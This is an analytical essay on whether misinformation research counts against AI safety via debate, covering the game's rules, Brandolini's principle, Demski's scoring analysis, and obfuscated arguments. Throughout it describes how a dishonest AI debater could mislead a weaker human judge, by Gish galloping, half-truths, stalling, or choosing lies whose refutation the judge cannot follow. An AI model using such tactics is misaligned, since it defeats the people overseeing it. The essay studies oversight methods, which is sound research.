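# Bullshit asymmetry and misinformation research as evidence against AI safety via debate

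## The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that people cannot settle for themselves. Two systems argue against each other, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They based it on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Research on misinformation seems to suggest the opposite. Falsehoods appear to take less effort to make than to refute, and people go on half believing them after a correction. Whether this counts against debate depends on exactly what the claim means and which parts of it the findings bear on.

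### Answers that people cannot check

Debate is a response to a weakness in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's candidate answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's preferences depend on an answer's length, persuasiveness and agreement with what they already think, as well as its correctness, so a model can raise its score without becoming more accurate.

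Human supervision becomes more difficult as tasks get harder. Irving and colleagues observe that a person can show a machine how to do some tasks. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. On still harder tasks a person can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Developers could train a system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be mistaken, so something would have to find the flaws in those, and so on. Irving and colleagues propose to end this regress through debate, in which two opposing systems argue until their remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to decide.

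Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they now study how it applies to fairly concrete systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person five to fifteen working days. The concern is that the agent might sabotage the work by returning false results, and that nobody could efficiently tell.

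### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

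The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. One model can play both sides, as the best Go programs did when they learned by playing against themselves. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can state its answer at step two and stop. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected developers to train a model on human verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. The judge may therefore be a person or a weaker AI model, and experimenters have used both.

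The rules let each debater choose its answer, so no debater has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, to see which wins. Here, "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" apply whether the answer was chosen or assigned. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of debate from another in AI research, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. The claim about lying does not apply to that procedure because it has no judge to persuade.

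Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. That answer alone is of little use, because the person asking does not know whether somewhere better exists. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the person would choose it if the debate stopped there. Alice then objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and he wins unless Alice has a further reply. Twice the person might have felt sure while missing a relevant fact, and both times the debater who stood to lose had a reason to supply it.

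The full case for any answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too big to show anyone, and a debate follows only one branch. If the question is where to go on vacation, for example, the tree might include the points that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is warm and doesn't require a passport for Americans. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why one branch can be enough. If the debaters are good at predicting which lines of argument will win, a debater with a better line elsewhere would have taken it, so the branch they took is evidence about the ones they passed over. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game from there and count the score.

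The novice does need to be able to count. In the vacation debate, a person can check the last statement with the passport office. Irving and Askell give the contrary case of a coin flip that the debaters have seen but the judge never will. Arguing about it doesn't help the judge.

### What the premise claims

Debate works only if, when Alice says something false, Bob has a reply that succeeds. Irving and colleagues call this requirement their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a ..."

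If lying is harder than refuting a lie, debate's proponents hope that at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hope that ordinary training methods would get close to such an equilibrium and produce systems about as capable as those trained with no safety measures. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains how the premise would lead to honesty. In the original proposal, the judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths under the best possible play, a debater playing its best never lies, because its opponent would expose the lie and win.

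The 2018 proposal treats the premise as unproven. Irving and colleagues write directly beneath it, "Whether this claim is true for any particular setting is empirical", and when they return to the claim near the end, they add the words "given a human judge". The addition matters because the same lie may be easy to refute before an attentive judge and hopeless to refute before a prejudiced one. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would correct judges' errors if the judges were above some level of ability and magnify them otherwise. They offer this as an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above or below that level.

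Researchers are still testing debate eight years after it was proposed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time going by their prior beliefs and 57.6% of the time after a debate. In the same month, Liu and colleagues published an experiment with 369 human judges in which rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and padding, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The two results are compatible, because a debate can make judges more accurate overall and still leave them open to tricks. Neither study tests the premise, since neither compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to refute a lie.

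### Three costs inside "harder"

In this premise, "to lie" has to mean lying and winning, since merely stating a falsehood takes almost no effort in any game. To refute a lie, a debater has to find the flaw, state it within the limits of the game, and get the judge to accept it. All three steps are easy in the passport example, which makes it easy to mistake them for a single step.

Another of Irving and colleagues' examples shows that a short refutation may not settle a dispute. The debaters argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Finding that mistake could take an immense search, but she can state it in one sentence. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so he still can't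 tell who is right. The debaters must narrow the dispute to a single inference, simple enough to check by its form alone. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

A debater can also know that its opponent is lying but be unable to prove it. Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes to produce its output. They wrote that this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

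Even someone with a specific suspicion may struggle to put it into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to judge whether a summary contained a flaw and to write the flaw out as a criticism. People given the written criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. But across models of different sizes, the researchers saw no clear trend of criticism catching up with detection. They concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". Those models were far weaker than today's, so the size of the gap in 2022 is weak evidence of its size now. The result does show that detecting a flaw and stating it are separate abilities, and that training can improve one without closing the gap between them.

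As Liu and colleagues put it, "Exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as such". How hard that is depends on the subject as well as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training in which a weaker AI model judged a stronger one, warns that its results may not carry over from mathematics to questions with no objective check, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

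### Which findings bear on which cost

Brandolini's principle, the adage that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, mainly concerns the work of finding and stating the flaw. The continued influence effect concerns whether people accept the correction. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how people keep relying on a retracted claim even while they remember the retraction. A debater could find the flaw, state it perfectly and still lose if the judge responds this way.

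The best-known result about online falsehood is about how it spreads, not about any of the three costs. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some 3 million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts did not explain the difference, since they sped up true and false stories equally. Popularity did not explain it either, since the people who spread false stories had fewer followers. The most likely explanation was novelty, because false stories differed more from what users had recently seen.

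Vosoughi and colleagues measured what people share. A falsehood with a head start does damage because the correction arrives late or reaches a different, smaller audience. A debate has one judge, who reads both sides to the end and shares neither. The dishonest debater may still have more striking material, since false stories drew more surprise and disgust in the replies, but sharing a story is different from believing it after hearing the best available objection.

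### The inference

There is a reasonable case for reading the two literatures together. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by AI, treats debate inside an AI laboratory and counter-argument against misinformation online as one approach at different scales, resting on a shared assumption that somebody can successfully counter deceptive content. If the approach is the same, a poor record in public life is evidence about its prospects in the laboratory. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

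1. Among people, refuting a falsehood costs more than deceiving someone with it.
2. Debate relies on people as judges.
3. So debate's premise is probably false.

The steps do not amount to a proof, and the weak point is the move from the first to the second. In debate, people are the judges and machines are the debaters, and whatever makes a human fact-checker slow at finding errors and writing them up need not slow a machine. Only the difficulty of getting a refutation accepted carries over directly, because a person still has to change their mind. (Replacing the person with a model trained on human verdicts would not obviously help, since the model may learn the same weaknesses.) But the liar is a machine too, and presumably a more inventive one than most people who spread nonsense online. Using machines on both sides makes both lying and refuting easier, and the inference depends on which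 becomes easier by more.

People who take the inference seriously can respond in three ways. They can accept that what we know about misinformation counts against the premise. They can reply that the rules of debate remove the conditions that make refutation so laborious elsewhere, for instance by letting a debater win by exposing a single flaw. Or they can hold that the premise is true only under certain conditions. Buhl and colleagues take this last approach, assuming that no debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side could feasibly find, and that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

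## The case against: nonsense is cheap to make and costly to refute

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book on quick and careful judgement, and had then watched a political talk show on which the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi faced the journalist Marco Travaglio. The show roughly resembled AI safety via debate, with two opponents and an audience deciding whom to believe. Those who think debate's premise is false can argue that if a practised talker can beat a well-prepared journalist in front of ordinary viewers, it is not obvious why replacing both men with AI systems would help the viewers.

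The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the same complaint in 1845, writing that his adversaries could state a half-truth in a few words, while showing that it was incomplete took "long and dry dissertations". Half-truths are especially awkward to refute because the refuter has to concede the true part first. In 2010 the Italian blogger Uriel Fanelli wrote that an idiot can create more bullshit than you could ever hope to refute. Fanelli's complaint is about volume, and a limit on how much each side may say would partly address it. Brandolini and Bastiat were complaining about the effort of answering each claim. A length limit would not reduce that effort and might make it harder to bear.

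### Why refuting takes more work

One reason is that there are more falsehoods than truths to choose from. Any set of facts that fits the true explanation also fits a great many false ones. Suppose a bridge collapsed because a bearing corroded. An honest debater has to give that explanation, however dull and technical it is, while a dishonest one can choose whichever false cause sounds most natural and would be hardest to rule out.

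People also demand less evidence that a claim might be true than that it is false. A single cold fusion experiment with odd results got a great deal of attention, and other scientists had to do a lot of work to establish what had gone wrong. Statistics has a similar problem. A small study can turn up an effect by chance, but showing that there is no effect worth caring about takes a much larger study, because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size. Ruling out an effect half as big takes about four times as many subjects.

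Refuting a bad argument can also take much longer than making it. For example, someone might argue that carbon dioxide cannot warm a planet because the atmosphere of Mars is almost entirely carbon dioxide and Mars is colder than Earth. Both facts are true, and the argument fits in a sentence. The obvious reply, that the Martian atmosphere is extremely thin, is incomplete because Mars still has far more carbon dioxide above each square metre than Earth does, as a well-informed opponent would point out. A full answer has to explain that Mars gets weaker sunlight, that it has almost no water vapour, and that a gas at low pressure absorbs a narrower range of infrared light. The audience has to learn some physics to follow this answer, and the original argument still sounds right.

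Finally, a speaker can make many weak claims at once. This tactic is known as the Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish, who used it in public debates with biologists. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that a false point takes one sentence to make and ten to answer, as Brandolini's ratio would have it, and that each side may use twenty sentences. The dishonest side makes twenty points, the honest side answers two of them, and eighteen stand. A longer debate doesn't help, because with equal allowances the honest side always answers one point in ten. (Proponents of debate reply that a single exposed flaw should be enough to win.)

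A debate over even a single point can become too long to finish if each reply is longer than the last. In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on an AI alignment forum, one reader imagined a debater who spends ten minutes arguing for a course of action. The opponent takes twenty minutes to explain why this is wrong, the first debater takes forty to explain why the objection fails, and so on, each describing a more complicated exception to what the other has just said. If the speeches kept doubling in length, the tenth would last about 85 hours. Any real debate has to stop long before then, right after a speech that sounded convincing to the judge.

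Some explanations of the asymmetry don't apply to AI debate. People who spread nonsense are often willing to attack their critics personally, and critics may reasonably decide that the fight isn't worth it. Insults don't deter an AI debater, and its training rewards it for objecting. The explanations above still apply because they don't depend on the refuter's nerve or patience.

### Liars and bullshitters

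Debate's premise is about lies, while Brandolini's principle is about bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the two and considered bullshit the greater enemy of the truth. He argued that a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it. A bullshitter may say some true things, but he wants to make an impression and does not care whether what he says is true.

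DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies this distinction to language models trained on human feedback. DeVilling defines an assertion as bullshit when the reward for impressing an audience governs it, rather than the evidence. The definition doesn't require intent, so a machine can satisfy it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and admitted that it had no access to a clock. DeVilling concludes that truth has no influence on this kind of training. That is too strong, since people who rate answers sometimes notice that one is wrong. But the influence is indirect, and it weakens as answers become harder to check.

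DeVilling is not writing about debate, but the definition seems to fit a debater too. In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, a debater is rewarded only for winning the judge's verdict, so it is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense even when it defends the true answer. Proponents of debate can accept this description, since they never expected debaters to care about truth, only to find that defending it was the best way to win.

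Still, it matters whether a dishonest debater is a liar or a bullshitter. To lie well, a debater has to know the truth in order to avoid it, while a bullshitter can skip that step and produce whatever is likely to sound convincing. Bullshit may also be harder to detect in a model's activations. Irving and colleagues suggested reading an opponent's activations, which would presumably expose a deliberate lie through a mismatch between the answer the model has worked out and the one it gives. If the model never worked out the truth, there may be no mismatch to find.

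Frankfurt's distinction also suggests an objection to Brandolini. In a 2019 online discussion of the adage among statisticians and their readers, one participant remarked that the asymmetry disappears if you don't care whether your counterarguments are valid. Human fact-checkers are slow partly because they double-check their facts, look for a fair reading of the other side and admit mistakes. A debater that aims only to win can produce refutations as quickly as its opponent produces nonsense. This makes the contest more equal but gives the judge little help in choosing between them, because the debater who is right argues as carelessly as the one who is wrong.

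### The argument against AI debate

A reader of the same forum essay made the most direct attempt to use all this as evidence against debate. Nobody can yet observe intelligent people judging superintelligent debaters on hard questions, so the reader suggested looking at arguments between people on questions easy enough that an informed observer already knows who is right. The test would be whether the right side wins when the judge isn't especially clever.

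The reader's example is the claim that you can't explain where the universe came from without God, which takes a few seconds to say. The reader argues that to see what is wrong with it, a person has to understand that a hypothesis like "God" can be short in English and still be complicated. That means learning the difference between what feels simple and the formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest full description. Hardly anyone can teach this to a stranger in the street. Instead, somebody asks who created God, somebody else answers that God has always existed, and the first person replies that the universe could have always existed too. Each side has a supply of short remarks that sound true, and the exchange doesn't settle anything.

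This is a poor example because many philosophers would deny that the claim about God is a simple error, so it is doubtful that the observer already knows the answer. The argument about Mars has the same structure without this problem. No informed person thinks the temperature of Mars shows that carbon dioxide is harmless, but the claim is still far easier to make than to answer in front of someone who knows no physics.

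The reader's other example is a thought experiment. A person who knows quantum mechanics only from popular books spends a week in a room with terminals connected to two superintelligences, then takes a mathematical test on the subject. One superintelligence aims to maximize the person's score and the other aims to minimize it, but the person doesn't know which is which. The reader expects the person to do badly because understanding of quantum mechanics is fragile. If half of what you have learned is subtly and maliciously wrong, you can't draw correct conclusions from the rest.

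The prediction is plausible, but the student's task is harder than judging a debate. The student has to learn a whole subject and then use it alone, whereas a judge only has to choose between two answers to one question. The student could also check the machines, for instance by asking both to work through the same calculation and looking for the line where they differ. Debate is supposed to find that line for the judge. The remaining objection is that the judge may need a good deal of quantum mechanics to understand the line, and can learn it only from the two debaters.

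The reader then argues that stronger AI would make things worse. Most bullshit today spread by a kind of evolution, without foresight. Few clever people set out to produce it compared with the number trying to understand the world, and when people are smart enough to design it, others are usually smart enough to refute it. In a debate between AI systems, one side designs bullshit deliberately, and there is one deceiver for every truth-teller. Debate would therefore favor bullshit more than ordinary human discussion does, and the reader doesn't think ordinary discussion is doing well.

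The opponent is as clever as the deceiver and can find the flaw in whatever the deceiver designs. The argument is strongest at the next step, when the opponent has to explain the flaw to a human judge much less clever than either debater. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that a simple description of the flaw isn't enough, because the judge also has to see that the flaw applies to the argument being debated.

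Debate can fail even if most lies are easy to expose, because the dishonest debater chooses which lie to tell. If there is one false answer whose refutation the judge can't follow, a good enough debater will find it and use it.

### When it pays to let a lie stand

These readers were discussing *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski that states this point more exactly. Demski, who is fairly sympathetic to debate, assumes that whenever an argument is bad, somebody could explain why. He calls such an explanation a defeater. A false defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too, and a judge who hears enough of them ought to reach the right conclusion.

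Getting the debaters to supply them is difficult. Demski changes the scoring so that the judge gives a verdict after every turn. A debater gains one point for a reply that appears to defeat the previous statement, loses two if their own statement appears to be defeated, and gets nothing for conceding or for saying something unconvincing. The penalty is larger than the reward so that a beaten debater will concede instead of trying to win the points back with another lie.

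Suppose your opponent has lied, and you can either refute the lie or concede. Let *p* be the chance that your refutation convinces the judge, and *q* the chance that your opponent then convinces the judge with a dishonest answer to it. Refuting the lie earns you roughly *p* − 2*q* points on average and conceding earns zero, so refuting is the better choice only if *p* is more than twice *q*. If your refutation works 60% of the time and the dishonest answer works 40% of the time, you expect to lose 0.2 points by refuting the lie. The lie therefore goes unchallenged, even though the true refutation is more persuasive than the dishonest answer. Demski points out that "you can lie to your heart's content" if refuting lies is hard enough that opponents mostly don't try.

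According to Demski, the argument for debate works in general only if the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. It isn't enough for the average lie to be harder to make convincing than the average refutation, because a debater can choose its lie. Few people would expect Demski's condition to hold in every subject.

The factor of two comes from Demski's scoring, not from debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. In their zero-sum game, a debater who is about to lose has nothing more to lose by objecting, so the danger is that the objections never stop, not that debaters stay silent. If there is a convincing reply to almost anything, the dishonest debater can keep replying, and whoever happens to speak last wins.

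Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pressed this problem in the comments. He argued that if every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring system can favour honesty, because nothing the debaters can observe in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones. Debate can work only if debaters eventually run out of convincing dishonest replies. Demski accepted this and defended a weaker position, that although a sufficiently intelligent adversary could probably find a convincing reply to any claim, dishonest replies might be much harder to find than honest ones. Debaters might then learn to be honest early in training and never become good enough at lying to give up honesty. After spelling this out, Demski reported being somewhat less confident in debate.

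If the hope is that misleading replies are hard to find, the forum reader's worry about stronger AI looks better founded than the examples about God and quantum mechanics made it seem. That difficulty protects the judge only until debaters are clever enough to find such replies. But Demski's supposition that they always exist is only a cautious guess about how easy people are to fool. If there are subjects on which an attentive judge can't be talked out of a true conclusion, greater intelligence won't help the dishonest side on them.

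### Is the adage true?

The argument so far has relied on Brandolini's claim, which has little support. He made it as a joke about television, with a number attached. Itamar, in *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter about responding to misinformation, describes the claim as a general observation, not an empirical fact, and prefers the more modest claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

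The figures people quote in support of Brandolini's law tend to come from single cases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, checked a popular YouTube video in which a pineapple importer made a series of medical claims. Yates said the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to check. At eight hours per working day, that is a ratio of 96 to 1, which would make Brandolini's estimate of one order of magnitude too low.

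Yates spent the three days checking every claim, telephoning experts, transcribing the interviews and writing an article that people would want to read. A machine debater wouldn't need to do most of this, and if it could win by refuting one bad claim, it wouldn't need to check the rest. The 15 minutes also leave out the time the importer had spent picking up these ideas and the time other people had spent inventing them. Itamar notes that people don't necessarily give up a claim when it is refuted, and that persuading them often takes further effort, which neither number includes. So the ratio of 96 to 1 reflects how long one person took to find the flaws in one unusually bad video and explain them to a journalist's standard. We can't infer from it how long a language model would take, or how many words a judge would need to hear.

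Several people in the 2019 discussion thought the adage was false as a general rule. One gave the counterexample of mathematicians, who can quickly reject an obviously wrong proof of a famous problem even though its author may have worked on it for years. Another agreed that mathematicians can do this but said that a layman who comes across the proof online can't. Both are right, and the distinction matters for debate because the debaters are in the mathematicians' position and the judge is in the layman's.

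The same critic mentioned Brian Wansink, a well-known researcher on eating habits whose work was discredited when other scientists examined his statistics. Wansink had built up that work over decades, and showing that it was unsound took much less time. The critic added that many of the errors were elementary, and that most of the effort went into persuading people in power to do something about them. Others also wanted to count the time it will take to correct the beliefs of people who follow Wansink's advice about food but have never heard his name.

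A further objection is that refuters make their job harder than necessary when they try to prove a claim false instead of showing that the evidence for it is weak. For example, it might be impossible to disprove the claim that beautiful parents have more daughters, because a tiny difference could always escape notice, but it is quite easy to show that the evidence for it is extremely weak. Hitchens's razor, named after the journalist Christopher Hitchens, is the principle that people may dismiss a claim without evidence if it was asserted without evidence. Dismissing a bare assertion takes no more effort than making it, so the asymmetry seems to vanish even without an examination of evidence in such cases.

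In a debate this helps up to a point. The honest debater can win by showing that the other answer has less support, without proving it false. But the judge must be willing to put the burden of proof in the right place, and a dishonest debater can use the razor too. When statements have to be short, most true ones also arrive without their evidence, and a dishonest debater can ask for proof of each with almost no effort. A dishonest debater that has learned that judges distrust bare assertions is also unlikely to rely on them. It will offer something that looks like evidence, as the argument about Mars does, and the honest debater will again have to explain physics to refute it.

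The best objection to the adage is that it rests on a biased sample. Most nonsense convinces nobody, and people only bother to refute the small part that catches on. That part catches on because it confirms a prejudice, someone with money promotes it, or it excuses what people were going to do anyway. It is hard to refute, which makes nonsense in general seem hard to refute. On this view, bullshit is easy to produce, but nobody can reliably set out to produce the kind that lasts.

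This seems correct as a criticism of Brandolini, but it is less reassuring about debate, because training deliberately does the selecting that happens by accident in public life. A debater argues before the same kind of judge many thousands of times, and its training strengthens whatever won. If some falsehoods reliably convince that judge, training will tend to select them, and the judge will see arguments that resemble the small part of human nonsense that caught on. The opponent's training selects just as strongly for convincing refutations. Brandolini's principle can't be used to predict which search will succeed, because no fact-checker has ever been able to rehearse a rebuttal thousands of times before the person who had to believe it.

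## The case for: how the rules of debate lower the cost of refutation

A fact-checker can't rehearse, and also works under rules that favour the other side. Nobody paid a rival of the pineapple importer to look for his mistakes. The importer could change his story once somebody found one, and many of his viewers probably never saw the reply. Defenders of debate can argue that conditions like these, which the designer of a debate game can set, produce the asymmetry Brandolini noticed more than anything in the nature of falsehood does.

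### An opponent of equal ability

Bob benefits from every mistake Alice makes, and he is as clever as she is when one model plays both sides. Irving and colleagues think debate relies on the two being evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger, she could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists legal scholars' complaints about inequality between the sides in adversarial trials: the more skilful advocate can win by tricks, American prosecutors have more money than the defence and better access to police and laboratories, and lawyers withhold evidence to ambush each other. When a model argues against itself, neither side has an advantage in skill or information. The paper leaves open whether a judge who hears two equally skilful and equally slanted accounts will reach the truth.

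When equally able debaters take turns, the order can still give one of them an advantage, since somebody has to speak last. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could write their statements simultaneously, or debate each question twice with the order reversed, or that the judge could give one side a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points the second player gets in Go. Reversing the order can also serve as a test of the debate. In the mathematical model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

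One debater may also have a harder task than the other. In the simplest version of Kovařík and Carey's model, the world is a list of facts, the debaters take turns revealing them, and the judge reasons perfectly but will hear only a limited number. Suppose the question is whether all fifty bolts in a bridge are sound, and they are. The honest debater has to show the judge all fifty, while the dishonest one only has to avoid showing any. If the judge initially thinks each bolt is as likely to be cracked as sound, and stops listening after twenty, the bridge will still look unsafe.

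A sensible honest debater would say that all the bolts are sound and challenge the other to name a cracked one, and the judge would then inspect that bolt. The simple model doesn't allow general claims like this, but Kovařík and Carey think that being able to make them, and to hold an opponent to them, is critical to debate's success.

### One flaw is enough

In competitive debating, judges penalise a team for leaving an argument unanswered, which makes the Gish gallop worth trying. Irving and colleagues reverse this convention by requiring a debater to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made.

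Suppose Alice makes *k* claims, each taking effort *c*, and refuting a claim takes *r* times as much effort as making it. Her speech takes *kc*. Answering all of it would take *krc*, but answering one claim takes only *rc*, which is less than the speech took if *k* is greater than *r*. With Brandolini's ratio, *r* = 10, and a speech of 20 claims, a full reply takes 200*c* and a single refutation takes 10*c*, half of Alice's effort. Under the old convention, a speaker who made 20 points and had two of them answered still had 18 left, whereas under this one she loses as soon as one is refuted. Bob can also pick whichever claim is easiest to refute, so every extra piece of nonsense gives him another chance of an easy win.

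A sensible liar will therefore make one claim instead of many. With *k* = 1 the rule saves Bob nothing, and he again needs 10*c* of effort to answer a claim that took *c* to make. She will also choose a claim for which the ratio is unusually bad, like the argument about carbon dioxide on Mars. Kovařík and Carey construct such cases in their model. One debater reveals a fact that seems to ruin the opponent's case, and the opponent can repair the damage only by revealing several others. This can waste any number of rounds, so a dishonest debater can stall until the judge's patience runs out. The one-flaw rule therefore works well against the volume of nonsense that Fanelli complained about, but does little against the half-truths that Bastiat complained about.

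Honest speakers also make mistakes, and the rule punishes those mistakes as severely as lies. If a careful debater gets each claim wrong 2% of the time, a speech of twenty claims contains at least one error about a third of the time. This is partly why *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped the instruction to vote against anyone caught in a lie. Its honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and judges couldn't always tell whether somebody had lied. The paper instead asked judges only how probable each answer was. Judges still mostly came down hard on obvious liars, but some dishonest debaters convinced the judge that the honest one was lying, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed like good tactics. The paper expects the stricter rule to become more useful as debaters improve.

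The rule works worst when a good case consists of many weak pieces of evidence. Ten independent clues that each double the odds of a conclusion turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If Bob completely discredits one clue, the odds are still 512 to 1, and a judge who gave him the win would be discarding an excellent case. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They admit that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

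They also suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly, they write, if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent clues combine this way if the judge adds up the logarithms of the odds, a case Kovařík and Carey analyse. Even then, a short debate can go wrong. Suppose thirty clues of strength 1 favour the truth and five clues of strength 3 favour the falsehood. The full evidence favours the truth by 30 to 15, but if each side may present only five clues, the judge sees 5 for the truth and 15 for the falsehood.

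Points that nobody answered may also sway the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and that Alice shows the weaker one to be misleading. By the rules she should win, but the judge may go on believing the convincing point. This worry has some experimental support. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 24 news headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. For some participants, they marked six of the twelve false headlines as disputed by fact-checkers. Compared with a control group, those participants believed the marked headlines somewhat less and the unmarked ones, including the false ones, somewhat more.

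This can be reasonable. If fact-checkers may have looked at every headline, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a headline is true. In a second experiment, on which stories people would share, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as true. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines, and the effect disappeared.

A debate judge has the same difficulty, since Bob may skip a point because it is true or because he needed to refute only one. The judge could be told that Bob's silence means nothing. But debate also depends on the judge concluding that no good reply exists when a debater doesn't reply to the final statement. So the judge has to ignore silence about the points the debaters set aside, but count it as evidence at the end of the line of argument they pursued. People could probably learn to do this, but the participants in the headline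 experiment didn't do it unprompted.

### Holding a debater to a claim

Someone who spreads misinformation can retreat to a milder claim under pressure and return to the original later. In debate, each side states its answer at the start. If Alice proposes Alaska for a vacation and Bob proposes Bali, Alice might want to switch to Hawaii when Alaska begins to look like the worse choice. Irving and colleagues say she should lose if she does, even though Hawaii might well be the best of the three, because Bali was enough to beat her original answer.

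Their best illustration of the power of such commitments is a debate about counting primes. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. The rules also require her to say how many there are up to 512, which commits her to a count for the upper half. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong. If she says 97, she is claiming 76 for the upper half, and Bob challenges that count. She must then divide the upper half at 768, where the true counts are 38 and 37, and again at least one of hers must be wrong. Each exchange halves the range. After ten exchanges, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

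The judge has done some addition and subtraction and tested one number instead of 1,024. Doubling the range adds only one exchange, so a dispute about the primes up to about a million takes twenty. Bob only has to say "upper" or "lower" each time. If every falsehood could be broken down this way, Brandolini's principle would be false in debate, at least for stating a flaw and getting the judge to accept it.

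But Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes up to 1,024 himself, but Irving and colleagues considered all numbers of up to *n* binary digits, for which the best method they knew of takes roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. For numbers of about sixty decimal digits, that is about 10 to the power 30 steps, far too many for Bob or anyone else. If Alice copied her counts from a table with one misprint, and neither debater knows where it is, Bob can only guess. He would get ten halvings in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts.

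Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify the same assumption behind the original theory, which supposed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Halving does nothing to reduce the cost of finding the flaw. (An argument with an error that neither side can cheaply locate is called an obfuscated argument, and it is the main difficulty for the conditional view of debate.)

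Verbal arguments are also harder to divide into parts than numerical ones. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles that they held among people at OpenAI in late 2019. In theory the honest debater could concentrate on the flaw in the other's argument, but the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject with new ones. The researchers responded by making the debaters pick one disputed claim and spend the next round only on that claim. The last round decided the whole debate.

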